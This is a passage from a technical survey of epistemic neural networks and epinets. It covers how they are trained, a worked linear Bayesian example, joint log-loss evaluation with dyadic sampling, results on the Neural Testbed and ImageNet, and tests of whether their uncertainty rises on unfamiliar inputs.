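Weight decay keeps the learnable part near zero unless fitting the data moves it away. Its strength should depend on the size of the dataset. With the averaged loss above and a fixed λ, duplicating every training example would leave the best weights unchanged, so the epinet's uncertainty would be the same after a thousand copies of the data as after one. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that dropout has the same problem. On the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues therefore adjusted both weight decay and the prior scale roughly according to the number of examples and the amount of noise.

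An optional bootstrap makes the training data depend on the index as well. Each example i receives a random vector c_i of length 1 with as many entries as the index, and keeps it throughout training. One version drops the example for some index values and keeps it only if

$$c_i^{\top}z>\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Since c_i has length 1, the product c_iᵀz is itself a standard Gaussian, so the example drops out for a fraction p of index values. Each z then has its own subset of the data, and nearby index values have similar subsets. The other version is for numerical labels and shifts them instead:

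$$\big(f_\theta(x_i,z)-y_i-\sigma\,c_i^{\top}z\big)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. The vectors have to stay fixed, because fresh noise at every step would average out and leave no lasting difference between index values. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an epinet on value estimates with unit vectors of this kind and an adjustable noise scale.

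Whether the bootstrap helps depends on the label noise. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) used ensembles to test it separately from prior functions. On the CIFAR-10 image set, where labels are reliable, bootstrapping did not improve on well-tuned prior functions, and dropping half the data for each particle made predictions worse. They then relabelled a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, so that some inputs had much noisier labels than others. With these labels, dropping 10% or 25% of the data for each particle clearly improved joint predictions, while prior functions alone barely improved on a plain ensemble. Osband and colleagues left the bootstrap out of their epinets for both ImageNet and the Neural Testbed.

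### Why a loss on single labels can give good joint predictions

The training loss scores one label at a time, so it does not reward correct dependence between labels. It also penalizes predictions that vary with the index z. For example, given many labels for a drawing that people call "rabbit" half the time, the loss is lowest when every value of z gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.5.

The dependence comes from the prior network instead. With squared error, the loss for one example and one index value is

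$$\Big(\mu_\zeta(x_i)+\sigma^L_\eta(\tilde x_i,z)-\big[y_i-\sigma^P(\tilde x_i,z)\big]\Big)^2$$

The trainable networks therefore have a different target for each z: the label minus the prior network's output. To match it, the learnable part has to cancel the prior network's variation across z at x_i. Where there are no data, the loss does not require this cancellation and weight decay discourages it, so some of the prior variation remains, along with its covariances between inputs.

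However, the learnable part generalises, so it also cancels the prior network's variation at inputs near the data and sometimes far from them. If the prior function for some z is a straight line, another straight line that cancels it at two points also cancels it everywhere in between. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in an ENN with ten index values, trained on clusters of points separated by gaps. When the prior was an ordinary random MLP, which was almost linear over the range used, the uncertainty collapsed in the gaps, just as it did for a plain ensemble of ten networks.

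They then built the prior from random waves:

$$g(x,z)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_{z,j}^{\top}x+b_{z,j})$$

The frequencies ω and offsets b are random but fixed for each z, and the designer chooses a length scale that controls how quickly the waves vary. With this prior, the uncertainty stayed in the gaps and grew with distance from the data. The method assumes that inputs a short distance apart really are similar, which is plausible for a robot's position and speed but much less so for the pixels of a camera image.

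Wang-Henderson and colleagues trained epinets with different prior networks on random functions in 1 to 64 dimensions. The prior network's design made little difference to marginal predictions but a clear difference to joint ones. The best joint predictions came from a prior network that they had first trained to imitate random functions from a chosen process, then frozen. The comparison favours that design because the test functions came from the same process, but it still shows that a designer who checks only marginal log-loss could miss a poor prior network.

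A fixed prior causes a further problem when an agent learns long-run values. The training target for a value function contains the network's own estimate for the next state, and so contains the prior function g twice. Diaz-Bone and colleagues rearrange the loss and find that the trainable network behaves as if the reward were

$$\tilde r=r+\gamma\,g(s',a',z)-g(s,a,z)$$

The prior difference acts as random noise on the reward, and each estimate passes it on to earlier states. Training separate networks for the expected value, for cancelling the prior, and for carrying the leftover uncertainty back through time avoids this. In a simulated pole-balancing task, this version gave higher uncertainty in states the policy rarely visited, and its uncertainty tracked the actual errors in value more closely.

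### The exact result for linear models

Osband and colleagues' Theorem 4 states that, in one special case, an epinet trained on single labels reproduces exact Bayesian inference. The assumptions are narrow:

- The true function is linear, with independent Gaussian weights of variance σ₀², and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance σ².
- The base network and both parts of the epinet are linear, and the prior network has the correct scale σ₀.
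- Training uses squared error with the label-shifting bootstrap, sets λ to σ²/(Nσ₀²), and finds the exact minimum of the loss averaged over all z.

As the dimension of the index then goes to infinity, the distribution of f(·, z) converges to the Bayesian posterior over the true function.

A small case shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose the delivery robot predicts its delay in minutes from two inputs. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 if the floor is wet and 0 if it is dry. The delay is the sum of the inputs times two unknown weights, plus noise of variance 1. Before any data, each weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The robot makes four crossings, all on dry floors, so every training input is (1, 0). Bayes' rule gives the posterior covariance of the weights:

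$$\Sigma=\left(4\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The epistemic variance of the predicted delay at input x is xᵀΣx. This is 0.2 on a dry floor and 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 on a wet one.

The epinet reaches the same numbers by another route. It represents each weight as a mean plus aᵀz, where a is a vector, and the variance of that weight is the squared length of a. Before training, a₁ and a₂ are the prior network's random vectors p₁ and p₂, each of length 1. Averaged over z, the part of the loss that depends on a₁ is

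$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\lVert a_1-c_i\rVert^2+\lVert a_1-p_1\rVert^2$$

where the last term comes from weight decay. The minimum is the average of the five vectors. In a high-dimensional space, random vectors are almost at right angles, so the squared length of their sum is close to 5 and that of their average is close to 5/25 = 0.2. For a₂ the data contribute nothing, because the second input was always 0. Only the weight-decay term remains, so a₂ stays equal to p₂ and its variance stays at 1.

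| Floor | Variance before training | Left from the prior network | Added by the bootstrap | Variance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (1, 0) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Wet (1, 1) | 2 | 1.04 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

If the four delays averaged 2 minutes, the robot predicts 1.6 minutes for both dry and wet floors, and only the variance differs. A fifth dry crossing would lower the wet-floor variance from 1.2 to 1.17, while a single wet crossing would lower it to 0.55. A linear ensemble with weight decay but no prior functions or bootstrap would have zero variance on both floors, because its loss has a single minimum that every particle reaches.

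The table also shows that without the bootstrap, the variance on the dry floor would be 0.04, a fifth of the correct value. After n dry crossings the correct variance is 1/(n + 1), but the prior network alone gives 1/(n + 1)², so after 99 crossings the estimate is 0.0001 when it should be 0.01.

A larger prior scale cannot fully repair this. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a lower bound on the mismatch between the true posterior and a linear ensemble with prior functions but no bootstrap, assuming the ensemble's average prediction is correct. By their measure, tripling the prior variance works best for the four crossings, but it gives 0.12 on the dry floor, which is too low, and 3.12 on the wet floor, which is far too high.

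Osband and colleagues fairly describe the theorem as a sanity check. It does not cover deep networks or classification, and it assumes the bootstrap, which they omitted from their main experiments. It also assumes an index with infinitely many dimensions, but the index used in practice is small. With 8 dimensions, the random vectors are far from perpendicular, and the dry-floor variance of 0.2 would typically be off by about 0.09 in either direction. With 30 dimensions, the typical error is about 0.05. This smaller error is consistent with their finding that a larger index improved joint predictions on both the Neural Testbed and ImageNet.

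### Choosing the prior scale

The results are sensitive to the prior scale. On the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues found that a smaller scale gave better marginal predictions, while joint predictions got worse if the scale was too small or too large. On ImageNet, a scale of 1 worked well and performance fell quickly when the scale became too large. Nair and colleagues set it to 1. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried values from 1 to 30 on CIFAR-10 and chose the best for each size of training set.

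For the robot example, the table gives the epistemic variance for three prior standard deviations after 4 and 400 crossings, all on dry floors, with weight decay set as Theorem 4 requires.

| Prior standard deviation | Dry, after 4 | Wet, after 4 | Dry, after 400 | Wet, after 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.077 | 0.19 | 0.0024 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0025 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 9.2 | 0.0025 | 9.0 |

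The data soon make the prior scale irrelevant on the dry floor, but on the wet floor the variance after 400 crossings is still almost exactly the square of the prior standard deviation the designer chose. By choosing the scale, the designer therefore decides in advance how uncertain the agent should be about things it has never met. If the robot asks for help whenever the variance exceeds 0.5, it will ask at its first wet floor if the prior standard deviation is 1, but not if it is 1/3.

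Dry crossings contain no direct information about the effect of water. They can inform the scale only if the designer assumes that the two weights are similar in size, an assumption built into the shared prior scale here. Tuning for joint log-loss on held-out data relies on the same kind of assumption, because the held-out inputs usually come from the same source as the training data. The designer can instead bring in knowledge from elsewhere, as Wang-Henderson and colleagues do when they train the prior network on functions they consider plausible, but the quality of the wet-floor estimate then depends on the quality of that judgement.

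## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are good

The wet-floor variance in the last example depended on a prior scale that the designer chose, so the designer needs a way to check it. An ordinary prediction can be checked against its label, but no dataset has labels for epistemic uncertainty. A robot that tries a corridor learns whether the corridor is open, but not how uncertain it should have been beforehand. One solution is to score joint predictions against observed labels.

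The joint log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the observed labels of several inputs together, so lower is better:

$$-\ln P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)$$

With one label, the joint log-loss is the ordinary log-loss. Suppose two people see the same rabbit–duck drawing and both say "rabbit". A model that treats their labels as independent gives this pair a probability of 0.25, so its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that outputs the second rabbit–duck table gives the pair a probability of 0.5, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Both models give each single label a probability of 0.5, so their marginal losses are equal and no test on single labels can distinguish them.

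The score also penalises a model that treats ambiguity as a lack of data. The second table gives a probability of zero to the two people disagreeing, so the loss is infinite if they do. A less extreme model, with two index values that predict "rabbit" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has a loss of 0.89 when the labels agree and 2.41 when they differ. On a truly ambiguous drawing, its average loss is 1.65, which is worse than the independent model's 1.39.

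The joint loss can also be split into one term per label:

$$-\ln P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}-\ln P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Joint loss is the total loss of a model that predicts a label, observes it, updates by Bayes' rule and then predicts the next. An ENN can make this update without changing its weights, by giving more weight to the index values that predicted the earlier labels well. In the example where two index values give "rabbit" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, one "rabbit" label raises the first index value's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and the predicted probability of another "rabbit" from 0.5 to 0.82. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, conclude that marginal loss suits a model that stays fixed after training, while joint loss suits one that has to learn from new data as it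 arrives.

### What a good joint score guarantees

Two theorems in *Epistemic Neural Networks* connect these losses to decisions. Theorem 1 states that for any number of labels τ, there is a decision problem in which a model with perfect marginal predictions does no better than random guessing if it multiplies them together to get its joint prediction.

The case of two labels shows why. An agent guesses which word each of two people will use for the drawing, and it earns 1 if exactly one guess is right and 0 otherwise. Everyone uses the same word, but the agent has not learned which. Guessing "rabbit" for one person and "duck" for the other always earns 1. A model that treats the labels as independent gives every pair of guesses an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent picks at random and earns 0.5 on average. In the general construction with τ labels, random guessing earns 1 − 1/τ on average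 out of a possible 1. With ten labels, an agent that does no better than random can therefore lose only 0.1.

Theorem 2 covers every decision problem with rewards between 0 and 1. Let P be the exact Bayesian joint prediction, P̂ the model's, and â the action that looks best under P̂. Then

$$\mathbb E[r(\hat a)]\ \ge\ \max_a\mathbb E[r(a)]-\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E[d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,\hat P)]}$$

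where the KL divergence d_KL is the model's expected joint log-loss minus the loss of the exact prediction. The proof first bounds how wrong the model can be about the expected reward of any one action. This error is at most the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any event. The agent may overrate its chosen action by that much and underrate the best one by as much again, so it loses at most twice the difference. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that the difference is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which gives the formula.

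The guarantee is loose. An excess joint loss of 0.005 nats limits the shortfall to 0.1, but at 0.5 nats the agent could still lose everything. The guarantee also covers only decisions about inputs for which the joint prediction is good, so a low joint loss on familiar corridors doesn't limit the shortfall in flooded ones.

### Choosing the test inputs

Joint log-loss distinguishes between models only if the labels in a test batch depend on one another. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen et al., 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a bag of coins that have independent, unknown biases. Learning from earlier tosses improves a model's score only if some coin is tossed more than once. If each batch consists of ten tosses of coins drawn at random from a bag of 10,000, more than 99% of batches contain no repeated coin.

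High-dimensional inputs cause the same problem, because the label of one random photograph carries little information about the label of another. The problem appears even in logistic regression, a simple model in which a weighted sum of the inputs determines the probability of the label. Osband and colleagues compared the optimal predictor with one that always assigns the label a probability of one half. With five or more input dimensions, their scores differed by less than a factor of two, even on batches of 10,000 random inputs.

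Dyadic sampling solves this by picking two random inputs, called anchor points, and filling a batch of typically ten by drawing repeatedly from those two. Repeating a single input would not work, because a model could then score perfectly by assuming that every label depends on every other. The table gives the expected joint log-loss, in nats, on ten coin tosses when every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

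| Prediction | Ten different coins | One coin, ten times | Two coins, five times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tosses independent | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| All tosses share one bias | 7.45 | 5.85 | 6.76 |
| Each coin has its own bias (correct) | 6.93 | 5.85 | 6.19 |

Only the last column separates the correct prediction from both of the others.

Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and acknowledge that someone could design a model that scores well on pairs of inputs but badly on larger sets. They expect this to matter little in most problems. In a Gaussian process, for instance, the relationships between pairs of inputs determine the whole distribution.

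### The Neural Testbed

When experimenters generate the data, they can compare each method with an ideal predictor that knows the true label probabilities. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) used random networks with two hidden layers of 50 units to assign one of two classes to two-dimensional inputs. They trained each method on 1 to 1,000 examples, at three levels of label noise, and tested it on single labels and on batches of ten. With so few input dimensions, they did not need dyadic sampling. They scored each method by subtracting the ideal predictor's loss from the method's loss.

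The competing methods included an ordinary network, an ensemble, an ensemble with added prior functions, and dropout. They also included Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight; a hypermodel, which converts a random index into the weights of another network; and stochastic gradient MCMC, which adds noise to training so that the successive weights approximate draws from the Bayesian posterior.

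| Method | Excess loss, one label | Excess loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 |

All methods had almost the same marginal scores, and their accuracy was between 79.0% and 79.6%. When predicting ten labels jointly, an ensemble without prior functions barely improved on a single network, although the grid search allowed up to 100 particles. Larger ensembles did better, but beyond ten particles the gain was within the margin of error. Prior functions reduced the ensemble's joint loss by a quarter, mostly where training data were scarce. MCMC performed best but took orders of magnitude more computation.

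Osband and colleagues later added the epinet and made the testbed harder, with 2, 10 or 100 input dimensions and dyadic sampling. The epinet's learnable part had two hidden layers of 15 units. For two-dimensional inputs, the whole ENN had about 1.7 times as many weights as the base network. The epinet's marginal predictions were about as good as the other methods', but its joint predictions were much better than those of a plain ensemble of 100 networks. It also compared well with ensembles that had prior functions, while using less computation.

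In 2023, *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* reported a rerun with ten random seeds. Most methods' marginal scores were again statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary network's, but the joint scores differed clearly and correlated with performance in decision problems.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-50s separately and combined them into ensembles of up to 100. They compared these with single ResNets of four sizes, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-200, with and without an epinet. They also took four methods from a public collection of reference implementations and tuned them for joint log-loss, while keeping marginal log-loss no worse than the published figures.

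Adding an epinet hardly changed classification error or marginal log-loss. But on joint log-loss with dyadic sampling, ResNet-50 with an epinet beat the ensemble of 100, even though it had fewer weights than two of the ensemble's members combined. The closest of the four reference methods, which models label noise that varies between images, came close to the ensemble of 100 and can be written as a particular kind of epinet. Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar image set, followed the same pattern.

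Joint log-loss improved as the number of index values per image rose from 10 to 3,000, although even a few gave better joint predictions than the ResNet alone. The team repeated the test with random crops and flips instead of exact copies, in case a model was exploiting the repetition. Losses rose for every method, but their ranking stayed the same.

The ensemble in this comparison had no prior functions. Adding prior functions made a large difference to ensembles on the Neural Testbed, so the ImageNet result does not show how much of the epinet's advantage comes from its architecture and how much from its prior network.

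A second difficulty is that ImageNet's evaluation set has only one label per photograph. Every copy in a dyadic batch carries that label, so the copies' labels always agree, even when different people would label the photograph differently. Suppose a photograph appears five times and a model gives its label a marginal probability of 0.5. The loss is 5 ln 2, or 3.47, if the model treats the copies as independent, but only 0.69 if it treats all of its uncertainty as epistemic. The second model scores better whether or not the photograph is ambiguous. This may help explain why making each index value's prediction more confident after training improved the epinet's scores, the joint log-loss most of all.

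The ImageNet test measures whether a model recognises that copies of an image share a label, but not whether it can tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. The CIFAR-10H comparison by Johnson and colleagues, which had many labels per image, is a better test of that distinction, and the epinet underestimated its uncertainty there.

### Uses by other groups

The testbed and ImageNet results date from 2021 to 2023. Since then, other groups have applied ENNs to their own problems. Wang-Henderson and colleagues scored joint predictions when they compared prior networks, but the following studies used other measures of success.

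Nair and colleagues used epinets in networks that solve differential equations and measured how often the true solution lay within a band of two standard deviations around the prediction. A well-calibrated band should contain it about 95% of the time, and among bands that do, narrower is better. They compared epinets with dropout and with a Bayesian network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is principled but computationally demanding. The table gives average band width and coverage at the higher of two noise levels, with dropout at the lowest rate they report.

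| Problem | Bayesian network | Epinet | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a curve | 1.16, 86% | 1.19, 100% | 1.56, 100% |
| Poisson equation | 1.52, 100% | 0.72, 100% | 0.59, 88% |
| Flow through a porous medium | 0.24, 91% | 0.76, 100% | 0.73, 100% |
| Nonlinear Poisson equation | 0.17, 54% | 0.73, 100% | 0.56, 100% |

The epinet avoided the Bayesian network's worst failure and ran five to six times as fast as that network, at about the same speed as dropout. But its 100% coverage suggests that many of its bands were too wide. For the porous medium at the lower noise level, the Bayesian network reached full coverage with a band of 0.11, while the epinet's band was 0.47.

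These bands combine epistemic uncertainty with measurement noise, so coverage does not test whether the epinet separates the two. In another experiment, Nair and colleagues varied the number of points at which training enforced the equation. The band narrowed from 0.33 with 20 points to 0.26 with 100, and was about the same with 500. Increasing the epinet's hidden layers from 4 units to 16 narrowed the band more, from 0.42 to 0.26, although this gave the network no new information about the equation.

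In *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025) trained language models to classify opinions in Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish. They used active learning, which uses the model's scores to choose which examples to label. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items found. Averaged over their settings, models with an epinet improved F1 by 2.39% over ordinary training while using 88% of the data. Models without an epinet improved F1 by 1.89% while using 91% of the data.

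The choice of score made even less difference. Mutual information gave an average gain of 2.32%, variance 2.26% and entropy 2.28%, although entropy does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In two of the languages the best setup used mutual information, and in the other two it used entropy. With three runs per setting, differences this small are weak evidence that the gains came from the epistemic part of the score.

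*Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) tests epinets in GFlowNets, models that build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. In one task, the objects were sequences of correctly matched brackets. In 16,000 samples, a model with an epinet produced 260 of the 1,430 valid sequences of length 16, and a model without one produced 207. At length 32, they produced 135 and 120 different valid sequences.

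They also tested the models on grids where the high rewards lie in separate regions. On a 16 × 16 grid with limited samples, the standard epinet did about as poorly as the plain GFlowNet. A modified version, which uses one randomly chosen prior network instead of the weighted sum, found all four high-reward regions. The gains were small on much larger grids. On a 128 × 128 grid, the distance from the target distribution fell from 9.74 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.14 × 10⁻⁵ with the standard epinet and 9.13 × 10⁻⁵ with the modified one. The pseudocode for the modified version picks a new prior network at every step, so it does not follow one hypothesis throughout, and some of its advantage may come from the extra randomness.

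Guilhoto and colleagues tested active learning on three synthetic problems, using ensembles of eight networks, which are ENNs in the broad sense, and no epinets. Their score for choosing examples, a bound on mutual information, helped most in a simulation of five linked particles that can each settle in one of two positions. After 1,100 labels, it gave a test log-loss of 71, compared with 122 for choosing by variance and 518 for choosing at random. On the other two problems, a method that spreads its choices across the input space did equally well.

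### A benchmark from the same team

Osband and his colleagues designed the ENN framework, the epinet, dyadic sampling and the Neural Testbed, so the test may favour their method. Some details support this concern. The networks that generate the testbed's data have the same architecture as the ordinary network in the comparison, which is also the epinet's base network. The team chose settings for the original competitors using a score that included joint loss. When they added the epinet to the harder version of the testbed, they adjusted its weight decay and prior scale for different problems but did not tune the older methods further.

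Other details count against the concern that the benchmark favors its creators' methods. The best method in the original table was stochastic gradient MCMC, which other researchers had invented. Osband and colleagues also varied the generating networks, using seven activation functions and widths from 5 to 100 units, without retuning the methods. The joint scores stayed highly correlated across these changes, while the marginal scores could reverse. The code is public, and the argument for scoring joint predictions is mathematical, so it does not depend on who made it. The margin between the epinet and a well-tuned ensemble with prior functions is less certain, because it depends on the tuning.

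Kirsch and colleagues accept the case for joint predictions but object that dyadic sampling tests updates on only two inputs at a time. They propose a more demanding test, in which a model updates its predictions on new labels by reweighting its hypotheses, as in the rabbit–duck example. The experimenter then compares the updated model with a copy retrained on the same labels. If the joint predictions are good, the two should perform about equally well. The test should use the most informative labels available, since those should change the predictions most.

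One experiment tested a dropout network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five new labels at a time. Each update reweighted 10,000 random dropout patterns by how well they had predicted the new labels.

| New labels | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | +2.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Chosen at random | +1.8 points | 0.0 points |

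Reweighting did not help with random labels and did harm with informative ones, even though the same labels improved the retrained network. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that random samples cover the high-dimensional weight space too sparsely. They expect that ensembles could run out of suitable hypotheses even sooner, because they have far fewer members. They did not test an epinet. An epinet can supply thousands of index values with little compute, but reweighting them helps only if some already predict the new labels well.

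## Whether uncertainty rises in an unfamiliar environment

An agent can use an uncertainty score to detect an unfamiliar environment only if the score is higher there than in the environment where the agent trained. Most tests of joint predictions cannot show whether it is, because their test inputs come from the same source as the training data. The most direct evidence on epinets comes from image classification, where it is easy to find images unlike the training images.

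### Epinets on altered and unfamiliar images

*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tested the existing ImageNet epinets, without retraining, on three other image collections. It compared the epinets with their four ResNet base networks and with ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 ResNet-50s.

- ImageNet-A contains photographs of familiar classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.
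- ImageNet-O contains photographs of things that belong to none of the 1,000 training classes.
- ImageNet-C contains the ordinary test photographs with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of severity.

On ImageNet-A, every model's accuracy was below 10%, and an epinet was about as accurate as its base ResNet. Larger ensembles were no more accurate than small ones, perhaps because the images were especially likely to fool ResNet-50s. However, the epinet's joint log-loss was far better than that of any ResNet or ensemble on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

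As on ordinary ImageNet, dyadic sampling gave every copy of a photograph the same label, so a good score shows that the epinet could learn a lot from one label. It doesn't show whether the epinet was more uncertain about these photographs than about ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues made that comparison using confidence, the average probability a model gives to its predicted label. On ImageNet-A, confidence was between 34% and 42%, and the models gave a wrong answer with over 95% certainty on fewer than 5% of the images. On ImageNet-C, confidence fell steadily as the corruption became more severe, although no model had trained on corrupted images. The plain ResNets showed the same decline, so an agent might not need an epistemic score to detect that its camera is gradually getting dirty.

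The results on ImageNet-O were much worse. The ResNets and ensembles were more confident about the unfamiliar images than about the familiar ones, and the epinets' confidence hardly differed between the two. When Lu and colleagues ranked all the images by confidence, the epinets separated familiar from unfamiliar best and the ensembles worst, but none did much better than a random ranking. The test is hard because ImageNet-O includes only images that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to a training class. Lu and colleagues suggest that an ImageNet-A photograph still contains some features of its true class, which compete with the misleading ones and keep confidence moderate, whereas a single misleading feature may dominate an ImageNet-O photograph.

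Sharpening the predictions after training improved the epinet's scores on ordinary ImageNet, but it worsened results on ImageNet-A and changed detection on ImageNet-O by less than 2%. Tuning a model on familiar data can therefore make it less reliable on unfamiliar data.

The detection test also left out the part of the epinet meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Confidence depends only on the average prediction, so, as in the corridor table, it cannot show whether different index values give similar predictions.

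An epistemic score might not have improved the result, though. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so it is low wherever that prediction is confident. An epinet also adds its variation before the softmax, which shrinks the variation when the base network's output is extreme. If a network chooses between "dog" and "cat", and the epinet's index shifts the log-odds of "dog" with a standard deviation of 1, the mutual information is about 0.135 bits when the base log-odds are 0, but only 0.003 bits when they are 6. An unfamiliar image that the base network labels confidently can therefore score far below a familiar, ambiguous one, even if the epinet's output varies equally for both.

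### Detection with an epistemic score

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports a smaller version of the missing test. Ray trained an epinet and several other models on CIFAR-10, then used mutual information across 20 index values to separate CIFAR-10 test images from three unfamiliar sets: house numbers, 50 unrelated classes from CIFAR-100, and random noise. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

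| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, confidence | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Epinet, mutual information | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| Ensemble of 5, variance | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Distance to nearby training features | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ray's own detector | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

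The epinet's score rose on unfamiliar images, but it detected them barely better than the ordinary network's confidence did. The gap of 0.008 is about as large as the variation Ray found across five runs of a slightly different version of the detector in the last row, and each baseline was run only once. On pure noise, the least familiar input, the epinet did slightly worse than the ordinary network. Ray's epinet was also simpler than the ImageNet one, because its prior network took only the base network's features and not the image. The study is small, and a better-tuned epinet might do better.

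Other ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty give similar figures. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, tested dropout, ensembles of five and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights. Mutual information gave AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.87 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The variance score was at most about 0.01 lower, and a score that measures only disagreement about the most likely class did worst. On ImageNet-O, with a newer network than a ResNet-50, mutual information reached 0.71 with dropout and 0.79 with the Laplace approximation. Both figures are well above chance, but the network and the score both changed, so it is unclear which made the difference. Hofman and colleagues warn that the ranking of scores may depend on the kind of shift.

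*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. Average mutual information was 3.2 times as high on the unfamiliar images for an ordinary ensemble and 3.4 times as high for the paper's variant. But with an AUROC of 0.87, a randomly drawn unfamiliar image scores lower than a randomly drawn familiar one about one time in eight. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day would have to accept many false alarms or many misses.

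### Agents in changed environments

Images leave out much of what can change for an agent, such as the effects of its actions. Charpentier and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning against four requirements:

- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains for longer in one environment.
- During training, an agent that samples actions from its epistemic uncertainty should learn faster than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
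- After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training one.
- After training, the agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty should also do better in new environments.

An agent samples from its epistemic uncertainty by drawing one hypothesis, such as one particle of an ensemble, and taking the action that is best under that hypothesis. If it samples from its aleatoric uncertainty instead, it draws a possible outcome for each action, so it often picks a risky action because of a lucky draw.

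Charpentier and colleagues added four methods of estimating uncertainty to a deep Q-network: dropout with 80 samples, an ensemble of 80 networks (apparently without prior functions), deep kernel learning, and a posterior network called PostNet. Deep kernel learning passes a network's features to a Gaussian process. PostNet estimates how dense the training data are near the current state's features and gives high uncertainty where they are sparse. The ensemble is an ENN in the broad sense, but none of the four is an epinet.

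The agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a two-link arm or land a spacecraft. The experimenters trained an agent with each method five times per task, saved 20 versions of the agent from each run, and tested each version for ten episodes. In the most extreme test environment, the observations were random noise unrelated to the agent's actions. In milder ones, the experimenters disturbed the observations, the actions, or physical parameters such as gravity and the length of the pole.

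| Method | Uncertainty fell during training | Detection of pure noise | Uncertainty reliably rose under most disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No | Poor | No |
| Ensemble | No | Poor | No |
| Deep kernel learning | No | Very good | Yes |
| PostNet | Yes | Very good | Yes |

The failures on pure noise are striking because that test should be easy. In the pole-balancing task, an episode ends once the pole leans more than 15 degrees, or about 0.26 radians. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so about four in five observations contain an angle the agent could not have acted on in training. A simple range check would flag most of these observations, but the disagreement among 80 networks did not. Varying the ensemble size from 10 to 80 networks made little difference.

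Deep kernel learning and PostNet are also guaranteed, in theory, to become uncertain when a state is multiplied by a large enough number. As the multiplier grows, a network with the common ReLU activation eventually becomes a linear function of it, so the features keep moving away from those of the training data. Their similarity to the Gaussian process's reference points then falls to zero, and the variance returns to its value before training. PostNet's density estimate also goes to zero, with the same effect. The proof assumes that the final linear function keeps every direction of the features independent.

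The guarantee covers only extreme states. The experiment also suited the guarantee, because it disturbed observations by multiplying ordinary ones by a random factor, which is the kind of change in the theorem. No method had a guarantee for disturbed actions. These were also the hardest case, probably because the scores depend on the current state and the action the agent intends. If a motor sometimes ignores commands, the state can look normal until the agent has drifted somewhere unusual.

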